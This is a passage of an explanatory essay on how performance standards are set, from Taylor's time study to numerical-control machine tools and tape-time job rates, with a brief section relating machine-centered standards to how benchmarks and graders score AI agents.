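# Performance standards designed around machines and the oversight of human and AI work

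## What is a performance standard, and when is it designed around a machine?

A performance standard is a stated level of time, cost or quality that people use to judge work. A machine shop may allow twelve minutes for a bracket. A software team may accept a change to a program only if it passes a fixed set of tests. Managers use these standards to plan production, quote prices, set pay and choose between methods, so a mistake in a standard affects decisions well beyond the job it describes.

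Between the 1880s and the middle of the twentieth century, engineers developed most of the techniques for setting factory standards for people working with their hands. As machines began to set the pace of the work and later do some of the checking, some standards came to describe the machine, and the worker figured in them mainly as a source of lost time. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they decide how to score what their systems do.

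### How an engineer sets a standard time

An engineered standard is the time allowed for a job, set by measurement or calculation rather than by past practice or bargaining. It is an estimate of how long the job should take a qualified worker who follows a fixed method at an ordinary pace. A shop can also use last year's average hours as a standard, but that average includes time lost to broken drills and late deliveries.

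The classic technique is time study. An analyst splits the job into short elements, times a worker through several cycles and averages the readings. The analyst then rates the worker's pace against an idea of normal pace, which counts as 100 percent, and multiplies the observed time by that rating to get the "normal time". Finally, the analyst adds an allowance for rest, delays and interventions.

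Suppose the observed cycle is 10 minutes, the rating is 110 percent and the allowance is 15 percent:

- Normal time: 10 × 1.10 = 11.00 minutes
- Standard time: 11.00 × 1.15 = 12.65 minutes

The rating lengthens the time because a normal worker would need longer than this one. At 12.65 minutes per piece, an eight-hour shift yields just under 38 pieces.

The two decimal places are a little misleading. Here is the same 10-minute cycle in the hands of analysts who differ only in how they rate the worker or apply the allowance:

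| Rating | How the 15 percent allowance enters | Standard time (minutes) | Pieces in 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Added to normal time | 11.50 | 41.7 |
| 110% | Added to normal time | 12.65 | 37.9 |
| 120% | Added to normal time | 13.80 | 34.8 |
| 110% | Normal time divided by 0.85 | 12.94 | 37.1 |

The last row reflects a difference in practice. *Z94.17*, the work-measurement glossary of the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), defines an allowance as an amount added to normal time, which gives 12.65. *Choosing The Right Performance Rating Method* (Ahmad, Abu Bakar and colleagues, 2026) instead divides normal time by one minus the allowance, so the 15 percent is a share of the finished standard.

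### The judgments inside the number

Rating is the most subjective step. NPTEL's *Performance Rating*, a lecture from an Indian engineering-education program, describes it as resting entirely on the engineer's experience, training and judgment. Observers disagree with one another, and Ahmad and colleagues note that a single observer may arrive at different standard times for the same task on different occasions. To make rating more systematic, the Westinghouse system of 1927 replaced a single estimate of speed with separate grades for skill, effort, conditions and consistency, which the analyst adds together. The analyst still has to judge whether a worker's skill is "good" or "excellent", and the skill grade alone can move the result from 22 percent below normal to 15 percent above it.

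Allowances are partly policy decisions. They usually include about 5 percent for personal needs and, for light seated work, 4 percent for basic fatigue. NPTEL explains that companies settle any further amounts with the help of consultants and through negotiation with unions, so the standard still depends partly on the bargaining that measurement was supposed to replace. The IISE glossary lists "incentive opportunity on machine controlled time" among the usual contents of an allowance. Workers on bonus pay cannot speed up a machine, so some firms compensate them for the lost chance to earn by adding minutes to the allowance. Some allowance tables also add as much as 8 percent for deep concentration, treating thinking as a source of fatigue.

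Even the average involves a choice. One of NPTEL's exercises gives 24 timings of a laboratory technician analyzing food in a canning factory, of which 23 fall between 15 and 23 seconds and one is 40. Students may treat a reading as abnormal if it is more than 50 percent above the average or more than 25 percent below it. Dropping the two readings outside those limits, the 40 and, narrowly, a 15, lowers the average from 20.0 seconds to 19.4. The exercise gives no reason for the 40-second run. The technician may have fumbled a sample, or may have tested one again because it looked wrong, in which case the slowest run was the most valuable of the 24. The IISE glossary recommends the opposite, usually spreading abnormal times back over the cycle. Either rule is defensible, but if the analyst drops the reading and forgets to allow for it elsewhere, the standard includes no time for such retests.

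### Taylor's time study and its critics

Tucker, an industrial engineer writing in a University of Illinois bulletin, traces time study to Frederick Winslow Taylor's work at the Midvale steel company in Philadelphia. Taylor wanted to end a standoff over piecework, in which workers held back because they had reason to expect that the employer would lower the rate per piece if they produced more. Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* recounts that accurate timing was meant to make a fair day's work "a question for scientific investigation" rather than haggling. In *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor made the study of how long work takes the foundation of good management.

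Time study set the pace of work, but it also had a second aim that matters more here, which was to shift decisions about the work from the person doing it to someone in an office. Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, observed that workers in each trade had learned it by word of mouth over generations. Managers were to collect that knowledge and turn it into rules. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, quotes Taylor's instruction that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and moved to a planning department.

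In an 1899 study at Bethlehem Steel, Taylor's team cut the pace they had observed by 40 percent to allow for rest, a figure that Literary Hub calls arbitrary. Careful timing could not make the resulting standard scientific, because so much of it depended on that guess.

The economist Robert Hoxie conducted the best-known early examination, investigating "scientific management" (Taylor's system and its relatives) for the US Commission on Industrial Relations in 1914 and 1915. Hoxie and two advisers, one meant to represent employers and one labor, examined 35 shops and consulting firms, most of them chosen by the movement's own leaders. They found seventeen sources of variation in time studies, any one of which could greatly change the result, and concluded that the resulting task times were proper subjects for dispute and bargaining. They still thought that time study, if done capably, could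 be fairer than the ordinary ways of setting tasks, at least for routine and repetitive work, but most shops assigned the studies to a poorly paid clerk.

The "Hoxie report" was Hoxie's own book of 1915 and never an official report, as Hirose (廣瀬) shows in *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study of the episode. The Commission's final report included a summary of the investigation that was harsher than the book. Among the reviewers who objected, Charles Mixter complained that both advisers were really labor men and that the team had tested Taylor's principles in shops that did not follow them. The second complaint has some force as a defense of Taylor's ideal, but much less as a defense of time study as shops practiced it. Engineers with no quarrel with management continued to concede the main point. Tucker still found no agreed scientific procedure after some fifty years of time study, and in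 2026 Ahmad and colleagues described rating as contentious.

One response was to remove the analyst's judgment of the worker's pace from the procedure. Predetermined motion times are tables of standard durations for basic movements such as reach, grasp, move and release. Methods-Time Measurement, published in 1948, became the best-known set. The analyst lists the motions in a job and adds up their times, without using a stopwatch or rating the worker. The tables can also supply a rating for an ordinary time study. In an example from NPTEL, the table gives 0.145 minutes for an element that took the worker 0.16 minutes, a rating of about 91 percent, and the average rating over three such elements is 95 percent. Two analysts who list the same motions will get the same answer, which is an improvement. But the people who compiled the tables still had to decide what a normal pace was, and the tables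 are much better suited to timing movements such as reaching and grasping than to timing judgments such as whether a casting is sound.

### Work that the standard does not reach

Accountants call work direct labor when it is charged to a particular product, such as a machinist's hour on a batch of brackets. They call supporting work, such as programming, maintenance and supervision, indirect labor. Standard times mostly cover direct labor, and firms spread the cost of indirect labor across their jobs through an overhead rate, which also affects how cheap automation looks. So when a new machine moves a decision from the machinist to a programmer, the bracket's standard time no longer includes that decision, even though someone still spends time on it.

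Other work goes unrecorded because nobody can fully write it down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a face without being able to list the features they used, and a machinist may similarly hear that a cut is going badly. But some unrecorded judgment isn't tacit. A machinist who slows a cut because the metal is unusually hard could say so in a sentence, if anyone asked and there were somewhere to record the answer. Romano Alquati, who studied the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s, argued that workers feed a continuous stream of small evaluations and measurements into the product. Pasquinelli relates that Alquati distinguished this stream from the information management uses for control. A better form could capture some of this stream, but not all of it.

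The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down once governments relied on them to steer policy. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Time study is an early example, and both workers and managers gamed it. Hoxie's team visited shops where managers complained that workers tried to beat the time-study man, but those managers based their standards on unusually fast workers. Omission is a separate problem, because a standard can leave out half the job even when everyone involved is honest.

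### Three marks of a machine-centered standard

NPTEL gives the example of a job with eight elements, seven done by hand and one controlled by a powered machine. The analyst multiplies the hand times by the worker's rating of 95 percent but leaves the machine's 0.30 minutes unadjusted, because machine-paced elements are by convention always rated at 100 percent. This is reasonable, since a machine's pace doesn't depend on effort. But as the machine's share of the cycle grows, less of the standard depends on anyone's judgment of the worker, and it becomes tempting to define the job by the machine's time and treat the worker's part as whatever is left over.

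A standard is designed around a machine when it has these marks:

1. Its unit is the machine's cycle or an automatic check.
2. Human action enters only as delay or error.
3. Whatever the machine does not register counts as zero.

If an operator hears the tool straining during a 10-minute cutting program and slows it down, the job might take 11 minutes and produce a good part. Measured against a 10-minute standard, the operator is a minute late, and no record shows that slowing down saved the casting. An analyst watching the job might have asked about the slowdown and added an allowance for hard castings. A standard taken directly from the program, such as the "tape time" that shops computed for machine tools running on coded instructions, is set without anyone watching the job, so the question doesn't come up.

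Machine time alone does not make a standard machine-centered. A shop can start from the program's running time and still avoid the second and third marks by studying how often operators have to step in and adding time for it. A machine-centered standard can also lose little, for example when an oven's timer and thermometer capture nearly everything that decides whether the bread is good. The third mark causes most of the loss, and its effect depends on how much necessary work the machine does not register. Standards built around people can lose judgment too, as happened with the technician's 40 seconds, but in that case the analyst had the reading and chose what to do with it.

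Pasquinelli makes a stronger claim, that techniques for measuring labor later shape the design of the machines that replace it. The argument is theoretical and draws on the history of clocks, steam engines and the division of labor. Other things, including wages and strikes, plainly shape machines too. If the claim is even partly right, a decision left out of the standard may also be left out of the equipment, because engineers are unlikely to build a control for a decision missing from their figures.

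### Agents, benchmarks and graders

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little human direction. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program might search the files, edit some of them, run the program, read the error message and try again, perhaps for hours. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent in this sense, though the same model may power both.

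Researchers compare agents using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A grader determines whether an agent's output passes. The grader may be an automated test, another AI model following written criteria, or a person. For the repaired program, an automatic grader typically runs a set of tests and returns pass or fail.

A benchmark score becomes a performance standard when someone uses it to judge work, for instance by requiring a certain pass rate before an agent may take over a task. If the grader is automatic, the standard has the first of the three marks. Whether it has the other two depends on how the benchmark's designers account for the person who wrote the instructions, noticed the agent going wrong, or repaired the result.

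## Why did the machine tool design that left out the machinist win?

Between 1947 and 1952, American engineers demonstrated two ways of running a machine tool automatically from a tape. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's motions. In numerical control (NC), a programmer calculated the motions from a drawing, so the tape could be made before any machinist worked on the part. Industry adopted NC and dropped record-playback for machine tools almost entirely. Many decisions about how to cut a part could then move from the shop floor to an office.

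In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble argued that NC won because the Air Force paid for it and wrote it into contracts, managers wanted control of the shop floor, and engineers preferred computation to craft. He did not think it won on technical or economic merit. On the evidence, his argument explains well why American NC became so complicated and expensive, but it is less convincing on why NC beat record-playback.

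### Recording the machinist or calculating the cut

Factories already had automatic machines for making one part in huge numbers. But most metalworking was done in small batches, and a machinist had to set up a general-purpose lathe or milling machine for each new job. Engineers wanted a machine that would run by itself but could switch to a new part with a change of tape.

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. The user cut a part in the ordinary way, or guided a stylus over a template of the shape, and the system stored the motion as electrical signals on magnetic tape. On playback, the signals drove motors that repeated the motion to within a thousandth of an inch. The engineers also planned to let users remove pauses, re-record mistakes, and play back a slow, careful cut at higher speed. GE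 never tried the system with its own machinists. The engineers cut the demonstration parts themselves, and Holmes recalled that they didn't tell the union about the project.

NC began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who had won Air Force support for the idea by 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined as a subcontractor, took over the project and demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. To make a tape by hand, a programmer had to:

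1. work out the path of the cutter's center, which runs to one side of the finished surface;
2. choose points along that path and replace each curve with short straight cuts between them;
3. convert the distances into the machine's number code and punch the code into paper tape.

Programming even a simple curve for NC took a lot of arithmetic. A straight cut across an arc of radius R misses the true curve by at most R(1 − cos(θ/2)), where θ is the angle the cut spans. If R is 10 inches and the error must stay within a thousandth of an inch, each cut can span only about 1.6 degrees, so a quarter-circle takes 56 cuts. With record-playback, someone could trace the same curve from a template in one pass. Noble reports that programming a complex part for NC took weeks or more. A programmer's mistake might also go unnoticed until someone ran the tape, whereas a machinist making a recording could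 see a bad cut at once.

Harry Palmer, Holmes's boss, valued record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let a plant hire cheaper people to run the machines once the tapes were made. It was not a plan to protect machinists' jobs. Noble faults the promoters of both systems for assuming that, once a tape existed, hardly anyone would need to step in when a tool wore down or a piece of metal was irregular. Unlike the design that won, though, record-playback still needed a skilled machinist to make the tape for each new part.

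### Who wanted the calculated tape

Buyers had real complaints about record-playback. It copied any error in the template, and the motors added more errors during both recording and playback. Making a recording tied up a production machine. Visitors to GE's demonstrations also thought that a system with some 200 electronic tubes was too delicate for a shop floor. That complaint applied at least as well to MIT's machine, which had 250 tubes and 175 relays by a rival inventor's count. Noble argues that further development could have fixed many of the faults in record-playback, as it eventually did for NC.

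More development would not have changed who made the tape. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that record-playback left the machinist in charge of cutting speeds and output, while NC gave control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" In 1946, GE had lost a bitter strike in Schenectady to a union whose leaders included many machinists. Remarks like Troup's, recalled decades later, show that managers saw the advantage, but not how much it mattered to them compared with the technical complaints.

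A later episode at Ford separates the two motives better. In the late 1960s, Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simple way to write NC programs with a calculator and a tape punch. He then had Ford's programming office prepare tapes by computer for the same three parts the machinists had programmed. The machinists' method took a quarter of the time and cost a fifth as much. The shop used it for straight cuts for a year and a half, until the union asked in contract talks for workers to keep the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to return to the computer method. This account is Kuhn's, and three parts is a small test. But both methods produced tapes for NC machines, so Ford's decision can't be explained by NC being better than recording.

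People inside the Air Force contested the choice for a while. Thomas Edwards, a metalworking specialist who monitored the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording motions would be a much cheaper way to control machine tools than calculating them. He helped the machine tool builder Giddings and Lewis win a contract for a record-playback mill at Lockheed, which was GE's only sale of its full system. Before the mill was finished, Giddings and Lewis changed the design to use tapes calculated from drawings. MIT supplied the computing equipment, and Air Force money reached the builder through Lockheed.

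The Air Force then created a market for NC. In 1955 it had been planning to stockpile large milling machines guided by templates, but officials rewrote the specifications to require NC. They ordered 105 machines, 63 new and 42 converted, when only three NC systems existed. The Air Force installed the machines in its contractors' plants and paid the contractors to learn to use and maintain them. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the competing controls, put public spending on NC at more than $62 million by that point. Companies developing NC now had a guaranteed buyer, which those developing record-playback lacked.

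The Air Force made this commitment without good evidence of savings. Two MIT economists had compared the laboratory's costs with estimates from New England job shops, which make small batches to order. NC cost more for the great majority of the parts, mainly because of programming, although the economists warned that the figures were hard to compare. Their final report nevertheless called NC "now competitive with conventional manufacturing methods". J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the laboratory and later wrote a history of the technology, *Numerical control* (1991), conceded in 1956 that detailed comparisons with conventional machining were extremely difficult. His remark, which Noble quotes, supports Noble on one point, that nobody had shown that NC was more economical when the government began buying it in bulk.

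### How a contract can shut out a faster language

The Air Force's influence is clearest in the programming language. The Air Force wanted to be able to send machining programs between plants in an emergency, and it wanted programs for five-axis machines, which move the cutter and the workpiece in five ways at once. Plants therefore needed a common language that could handle the hardest work any of them might do.

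Douglas Ross's group at MIT designed one called APT, for Automatically Programmed Tools, and a consortium of aircraft companies developed it with Air Force support. A programmer described the part's geometry and the tool's motions in English-like statements. A large computer calculated the cutter's positions, and another program translated them into the code for a particular machine. Rosenberg estimated that APT cost at least $33 million in public and private money. Max Brown recounts that Northrop, a consortium member that was planning new aircraft in 1957, knew APT might not be ready in time.

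APT's generality was useful to a company that machined wing panels, but a small shop drilling holes in brackets paid for the same generality and got little from it. APT needed the largest available computers, and its first programmers were professional mathematicians.

A. S. Thomas, Inc. offered a simpler alternative, NUFORM, in which the programmer entered numbers instead of English-like statements. It was meant for shops without large computers or mathematicians on staff. In 1974 the Numerical Control Society compared programming languages for the US Army Electronics Command and found NUFORM the easiest to learn. The same parts took a third to half as long to program in NUFORM as in APT.

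Many defense contracts required suppliers to deliver their programs in APT, which removed NUFORM's advantage on those jobs. A program that takes 12 hours to write in APT would take 4 to 6 in NUFORM, so under ordinary competition a NUFORM shop could bid lower. On these contracts, it had to write the program in APT anyway or lose the work. Noble reports that Thomas lost contracts despite consistently bidding lower. The requirement also affected nonmilitary work, because once a company had bought the computers and trained its staff for APT, using another language for its other jobs meant paying for two systems.

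Thomas, who had a product to sell, told a Senate committee in 1971 that the APT requirement was holding back the spread of NC. In the late 1960s he had offered to put NUFORM in the public domain if the government would support its development, but the Defense Department declined. The department had a reason to insist on one language, since programs in many languages would have been harder to move between plants. In 1976 a report by the Comptroller General, the head of the government's auditing office, praised APT as a good example of standardization. But the contracts that secured this compatibility gave no credit for saving the programmer's time, so a language could lose to APT even if programming in it was two or three times as fast.

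### Slow adoption outside aerospace

In 1958 the business magazine *Dun's Review* predicted that NC machines would make up half of the machine tools manufactured by 1963. In 1973 the trade magazine *American Machinist* found that they were still less than 1 percent of the machine tools in use. That figure somewhat understates their importance, because old lathes can stay in service for decades and NC machines did more work than the average tool. Noble puts them at perhaps several percent of capacity. Their number had also grown tenfold since 1963. Ownership was very uneven. Shops with fewer than 100 employees made up 83 percent of the industry but had only 22 percent of the NC machines. According to testimony at Senate hearings in 1971, 95 percent of small firms owned none.

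Small firms had good reason to wait before buying the early machines. In 1959 the machines in aircraft plants were out of action about 80 percent of the time, partly because of breakdowns and partly because programmers couldn't supply tapes fast enough. Aircraft companies could pass the cost of this downtime on to the government, but job shops had to pay it themselves, along with the cost of programmers and computer time. The Small Business Administration offered loans covering up to 85 percent of a machine's price, but these didn't reduce the cost of making tapes. It made only 66 of the loans in three years and ended the program in 1970.

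Economists distinguish an "epidemic" model of adoption, in which a technology spreads as firms learn about it from each other, from a "probit" model, in which each firm adopts once its own circumstances make the purchase worthwhile. Fenster (2023), in *The Diffusion of Numerically-Controlled Tools*, found that the probit model better explained how American metalworking firms converted their turning tools to NC. This fits the complaints of the small shops, most of which had surely heard of NC by 1971. But the finding doesn't show whether the costs that deterred them came from NC itself or from the version the Air Force had paid for.

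Positioning machines, a simpler form of NC, move a tool to a point and then drill or make a straight cut. They were much cheaper than contouring machines, which follow complex curves, and in the 1960s they outsold them by roughly ten to one with no comparable Air Force program behind them. In 1971, well over 90 percent of contouring machines were in aircraft and related firms. Customers outside aerospace were buying NC, but mostly not the contouring machines that the Air Force had promoted.

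### What numerical control did better

The Air Force had a machining problem, which *Numerical Control Programming*, a textbook account, traces to the jet engine. Faster combat aircraft put more stress on their structural parts, which needed more complicated shapes and so became more expensive to machine. Noble argues that this requirement came from a choice about aircraft design. Soviet designers accepted heavier parts and used more powerful engines, giving the MiG-19 a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.70, against 0.38 for the American F-86. The comparison is a little unfair, because the F-86 was several years older. Noble is right that other designs were possible, but the Air Force still needed a way to machine the parts for the aircraft it had chosen.

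Record-playback was poorly suited to the hardest of those parts because a machinist can't steer five coordinated motions by hand, so there was nothing to record. Noble accepts that recording was limited to what a machinist could do, but estimates that this covered more than 90 percent of metalworking. Repeatability is a weaker argument for NC, since a recorded tape could also produce the same part repeatedly. Design changes favored NC more clearly. If an engineer moved a hole by a quarter of an inch, a programmer could change the numbers, whereas with record-playback someone would have to edit the recording or a machinist would have to cut the part again.

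The history of robots also complicates the claim that managers rejected recording because it gave workers too much control. Unimation, the first manufacturer of industrial robots, built its first machine in 1958 and sold it to General Motors three years later. A worker guided the robot's arm through a job such as spot welding, and the robot repeated the motions. Unimation's founder, Joseph Engelberger, rejected NC as too expensive and difficult, because a robot's movements are much harder to describe mathematically than a milling machine's. Managers often objected that workers who programmed the robots would slow the job down, but companies bought them anyway. Recording could win despite the same worry about control when its technical advantage was large enough.

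Japanese and West German manufacturers made simpler NC instead of record-playback, which suggests that Air Force money wasn't all that kept record-playback from winning. In 1973 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc alone made more NC machines for the commercial market than all American builders combined. West German builders, shut out of American military contracts, concentrated on cheaper machines that were easier to program. But manufacturers in both countries started after the United States had paid for much of the early development, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

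*Learning and path-dependence in the diffusion of innovations* (Mazzoleni, 1997) treats the spread of NC tools as a case of path dependence, in which early choices shape what later users find cheap and familiar. Path dependence could explain much of APT's hold on American industry even if no one intended to weaken machinists. The aircraft companies had already paid for the computers, training and programs, and each new user had a reason to choose a system compatible with theirs. Noble also describes this effect, but puts more weight on who had the power to make the early choices.

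During the 1970s, small computers became cheap enough for builders to put them in a machine's controls. An operator could then enter or correct a program at the machine, which removed much of the advantage of recording a cut by hand. In 1984 B. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that NC was mainly a job-shop tool and worked well only under an experienced machinist. Kuttner said that 90 percent of NC machines were in job shops. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book there, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the NC equipment.

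Fallows was right about who owned most of the machines, but the survey also supports Kuttner in part. Those larger plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so NC was no longer concentrated in them. The smaller plants' share of NC machines had risen from 22 percent in 1973 to about 40 percent. Kuttner based his claim about who controlled the machines on personal experience, and ownership figures can't confirm or refute it.

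In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, the sociologist Maryellen Kelley (1990) asked how workplaces that let blue-collar machinists program differ from those that don't. The existence of both kinds counts against the idea that NC by its nature takes programming away from machinists. Noble also insisted that technology leaves people a range of choices. At Ford, Kuhn's two machinists had already shown that they could write the tapes, but managers decided not to let them.

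## How did machine running time become the standard for machinists, and what did it leave out?

Once programmers in an office were writing the tapes, managers could calculate a job's running time before anyone ran it. Many American plants based the machinist's standard on this figure, the "tape time". Its advantage over the stopwatch was that no analyst had to judge whether a worker was fast or slow. But it was the time for a job in which nothing went wrong, and much of the operator's work was preventing problems or fixing them.

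Most of the evidence from inside the plants comes from one historian, Noble, who openly sympathized with the machinists. But he also quotes many managers, whose remarks are especially useful because they often conceded points the unions were making.

### From the program to the job rate

A program fixes the tool's path and its feed, which is the speed at which the tool advances through the metal. The time for a cut is the length of the path divided by the feed, so 60 inches at 10 inches per minute takes 6 minutes. The postprocessor, which turned a program into a particular machine's code, could give the total within seconds. Managers then added a fixed allowance:

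job rate = tape time + allowance for loading, unloading and delays

With a tape time of 30 minutes and an allowance of 6, the operator has 36 minutes for each part.

Kearney and Trecker, a machine tool builder in Milwaukee, set its rates at tape time plus a "delay allowance". One manager there called the time for an NC job "black and white", whereas ordinary time studies gave estimates that workers could negotiate. Warner and Swasey, which made lathes in Cleveland, used tape time to set the base rate for its incentive pay. An operator at Boeing in Seattle said that its standards ran to the hundredth of a minute and that the times "were always going wrong". A speck of dust could upset the tape reader, and operators often had to slow the cut to get a good part.

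However exact the tape time, the allowance was still somebody's estimate.

Warner and Swasey's allowance included a permissible number of manual interventions, so the company's managers knew that operators had to step in. But an allowance fixed in advance can't account for differences between batches. If it covers two interventions and a batch of rough castings needs five, the other three make the operator late. The Small Business Administration, in a 1971 study that Noble quotes, expected someone to explain such deviations to management at the end of the day or the run. A good explanation might satisfy the foreman, but the next rough batch would also be late unless someone revised the allowance.

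At TRW's plant in Cleveland, managers hoped tape time would end "pacing", in which workers jointly held down their output. Taylor had taken up the stopwatch for much the same reason. One TRW manager said that once the tape was in and the speed control was locked, "the operator is helpless". Other managers came to accept that tape time alone was an unrealistic standard, because machines so often broke down or needed unscheduled intervention.

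### What operators did while the tape ran

In their final report on the first NC milling machine, MIT's engineers wrote that a full-time operator "will contribute nothing to the metal-cutting operation", although they thought someone should watch. Operators described a good deal of work that their job rates did not record:

- They read tapes to find mistakes. John Glavin ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Lester, Pennsylvania. One of his tapes was supposed to cover 80 positions but skipped from the 39th to the 41st. A corrected tape would have taken about two hours, so he put in the missing step himself.
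- They compensated for tool wear. A carbide cutter wears down imperceptibly, but the wear can leave a critical slot half a thousandth of an inch too small.
- They adjusted for the metal. Rough castings vary, and a casting can bend slightly in its clamps, so that a flat cut turns out curved when the operator releases it.
- They watched and listened for faults. Robert Kraweczyk, an operator at Allen-Bradley in Milwaukee, said that when a certain fuse blew, the table kept moving although the spindle had stopped working.
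- They stopped bad cuts, or tried to. Another of Glavin's tapes moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in a hole. The machine threw the drill fifty feet across the shop, and it knocked off a helper's hat. Glavin decided after that to learn how the tapes worked.

A comparison with the tape time would show Glavin's repair of the skipped position as a short delay, but it would not show the two hours he saved.

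Glavin had reason to pick dramatic incidents, because he was talking to the newspaper of his union, and the union, the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (UE), wanted higher pay for NC operators. But some people who built the machines agreed with him. Murray Kanes, who helped design an early NC system at Bendix, stressed the importance of the override, a dial that let the operator slow down or speed up the programmed feed. He thought operators would need it to limit the time and parts lost to other people's engineering and programming mistakes.

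Glavin could have reported the skipped position in one line, but at some plants the rules gave operators a reason to keep quiet about such repairs, so those companies were unlikely to find out how often production depended on them. A man who installed NC punch presses told Noble that operators often taught themselves to edit tapes even though they weren't allowed to know how. He once watched an operator correct a tape with a hand punch, filling the wrong holes with bits of paper from the garbage.

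Not every NC job needed this much skill. The trade magazine *American Machinist* described a small shop in Lincoln, Nebraska, where a man with an intellectual disability ran an NC machining center well, partly because he was willing to watch every step. The machines also seem to have been a good investment in the long run. NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation* summarizes work by the economists Leah Platt Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith, who compared industries by their exposure to computer-controlled machine tools between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries invested faster and had higher labor productivity. This is good evidence against treating the early breakdowns as typical of the technology. But productivity was measured for each industry as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the output depended on operators correcting the program.

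### The contest over the override

At TRW, supervisors noticed that operators had set the override dials on the NC lathes to 80 percent of the programmed feed. The setting was the same throughout the shop and on every shift, apparently by informal agreement. Managers called it the "80 percent syndrome". Some wanted to lock the dials, while others admitted that operators needed the dials to make good parts. Some programmers also wanted the dials left unlocked so that operators wouldn't bother them with small problems.

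TRW's managers eventually responded by programming the feeds at 120 percent of the speed they wanted. Operators at Cincinnati Milacron also ran at 80 percent. At Brown and Sharpe in Rhode Island, operators ran at 70 percent, and management programmed the feeds at 130 percent.

Suppose a 30-minute program consists entirely of cutting. At 80 percent it takes 30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5 minutes. Reprogramming it at 120 percent reduces the tape time to 30 ÷ 1.20 = 25 minutes, and at 80 percent that version takes 25 ÷ 0.80 = 31.25 minutes. The true feed is then 1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, or 96 percent of the feed managers originally wanted.

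| Programmed feed | Override setting | True feed | Minutes per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.00 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 37.50 |
| 120% | 80% | 96% | 31.25 |
| 130% | 70% | 91% | 32.97 |
| 120% | 100% | 120% | 25.00 |

Managers got back most of the lost time in what one TRW supervisor called "a game," but the tape time no longer matched the speed anyone thought was right for the part. A new operator who trusted the program and left the dial at 100 percent would cut 20 percent too fast. An operator who knew the programmed feed was inflated would have to set the dial to about 83 percent to get the proper one, which would look like slacking. If the shop also took its standard from the new tape, a part cut at the right speed would take five minutes longer than the standard allowed.

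The operators in a shop may have been protecting the parts, giving themselves an easier day, or both. The uniform setting is good evidence for the managers' view that operators wanted an easier day. Hard castings and worn tools turn up irregularly, so if operators had slowed down only for those, the dials would have varied from machine to machine and from hour to hour. But a uniform setting could also have been a reasonable correction if the programmers were consistently setting feeds too high, and early programmers often knew little about cutting metal. A machinist at Boeing said "the parts would all be scrap" without the operators' knowledge of each machine's quirks.

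Running time alone doesn't show why an operator slowed the machine. Two operators might each take 37.5 minutes to run a 30-minute program, one because the casting is unusually hard and the other to stretch out the work. If both parts pass inspection, the two jobs still differ in what would have happened at full speed, which nobody observed. A plant could have learned something by running similar castings at both settings and comparing the scrap, but that would give an average for the batch and wouldn't show why any one operator slowed down.

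The right speed also depends on what the part is worth. If an hour on the machine costs $60, the extra 7.5 minutes cost $7.50. For a $300 casting, slowing down saves money if it lowers the chance of scrap by more than 2.5 percentage points. For a $20 bracket, the chance would have to fall by more than 37.5 points. Neither a rule of always running at 100 percent nor an agreement to always run at 80 percent would be right for every part.

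Both ways of paying operators made the problem worse. Most NC operators earned a fixed daily rate, so they lost no money by cutting more slowly. An operator on an incentive plan like Warner and Swasey's could lose money by slowing down to save a casting.

Operators and managers also began to make the dial give false readings. Operators at General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, used a screwdriver to shift the dial's face so that it read 100 percent when the machine was running slower. Hamilton Standard, in Connecticut, required operators to run at 100 percent unless a programmer or foreman gave permission. When supervisors found this hard to enforce, the company installed switches that disconnected the override without the operator's knowledge. The switches would stop operators from stalling, but they would also keep the machine at 100 percent when an operator had heard the tool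 straining, turned down the feed and believed that the cut had slowed.

### What grade is a machinist who runs a tape?

Managers reasoned that if the skill was in the tape, the operator should earn less. Earl Lundgren studied seven Midwestern companies with NC machines in 1969, and most believed that a semi-skilled operator could do an adequate job. Kearney and Trecker gave NC operators a lower grade and less pay than operators of conventional machines. Brown and Sharpe paid NC operators the same or more because, as a manager put it, "small errors cost big bucks" on such expensive equipment.

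TRW, Warner and Swasey and Boeing later raised the grade and pay of NC operators. According to Noble, companies more often paid a premium "under the table" and left the official grade alone, apparently hoping that less skilled people could eventually run the machines. Someone reading the grade schedule at such a company would conclude that NC work took little skill, even though managers were paying extra for skilled operators.

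The United Auto Workers won a clearer decision against General Motors. In 1960 GM installed an NC drill at a Fisher Body plant in Detroit, gave its operator the same grade as a conventional drill operator, and assigned the programming to an engineer outside the union. The union objected to both. In 1961 the arbitrator ruled that the NC job carried more responsibility and should pay more. He also ruled that programming this fairly simple machine was still the planning work that toolmakers had always done, so GM could not take it from them.

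Few unions did as well. When the machinists' union examined 22 plants in 1969, its researchers found that grades depended mainly on how strong the local union was and how well it bargained. A job's grade is therefore poor evidence of how much skill the job needed.

### The pay dispute at General Electric

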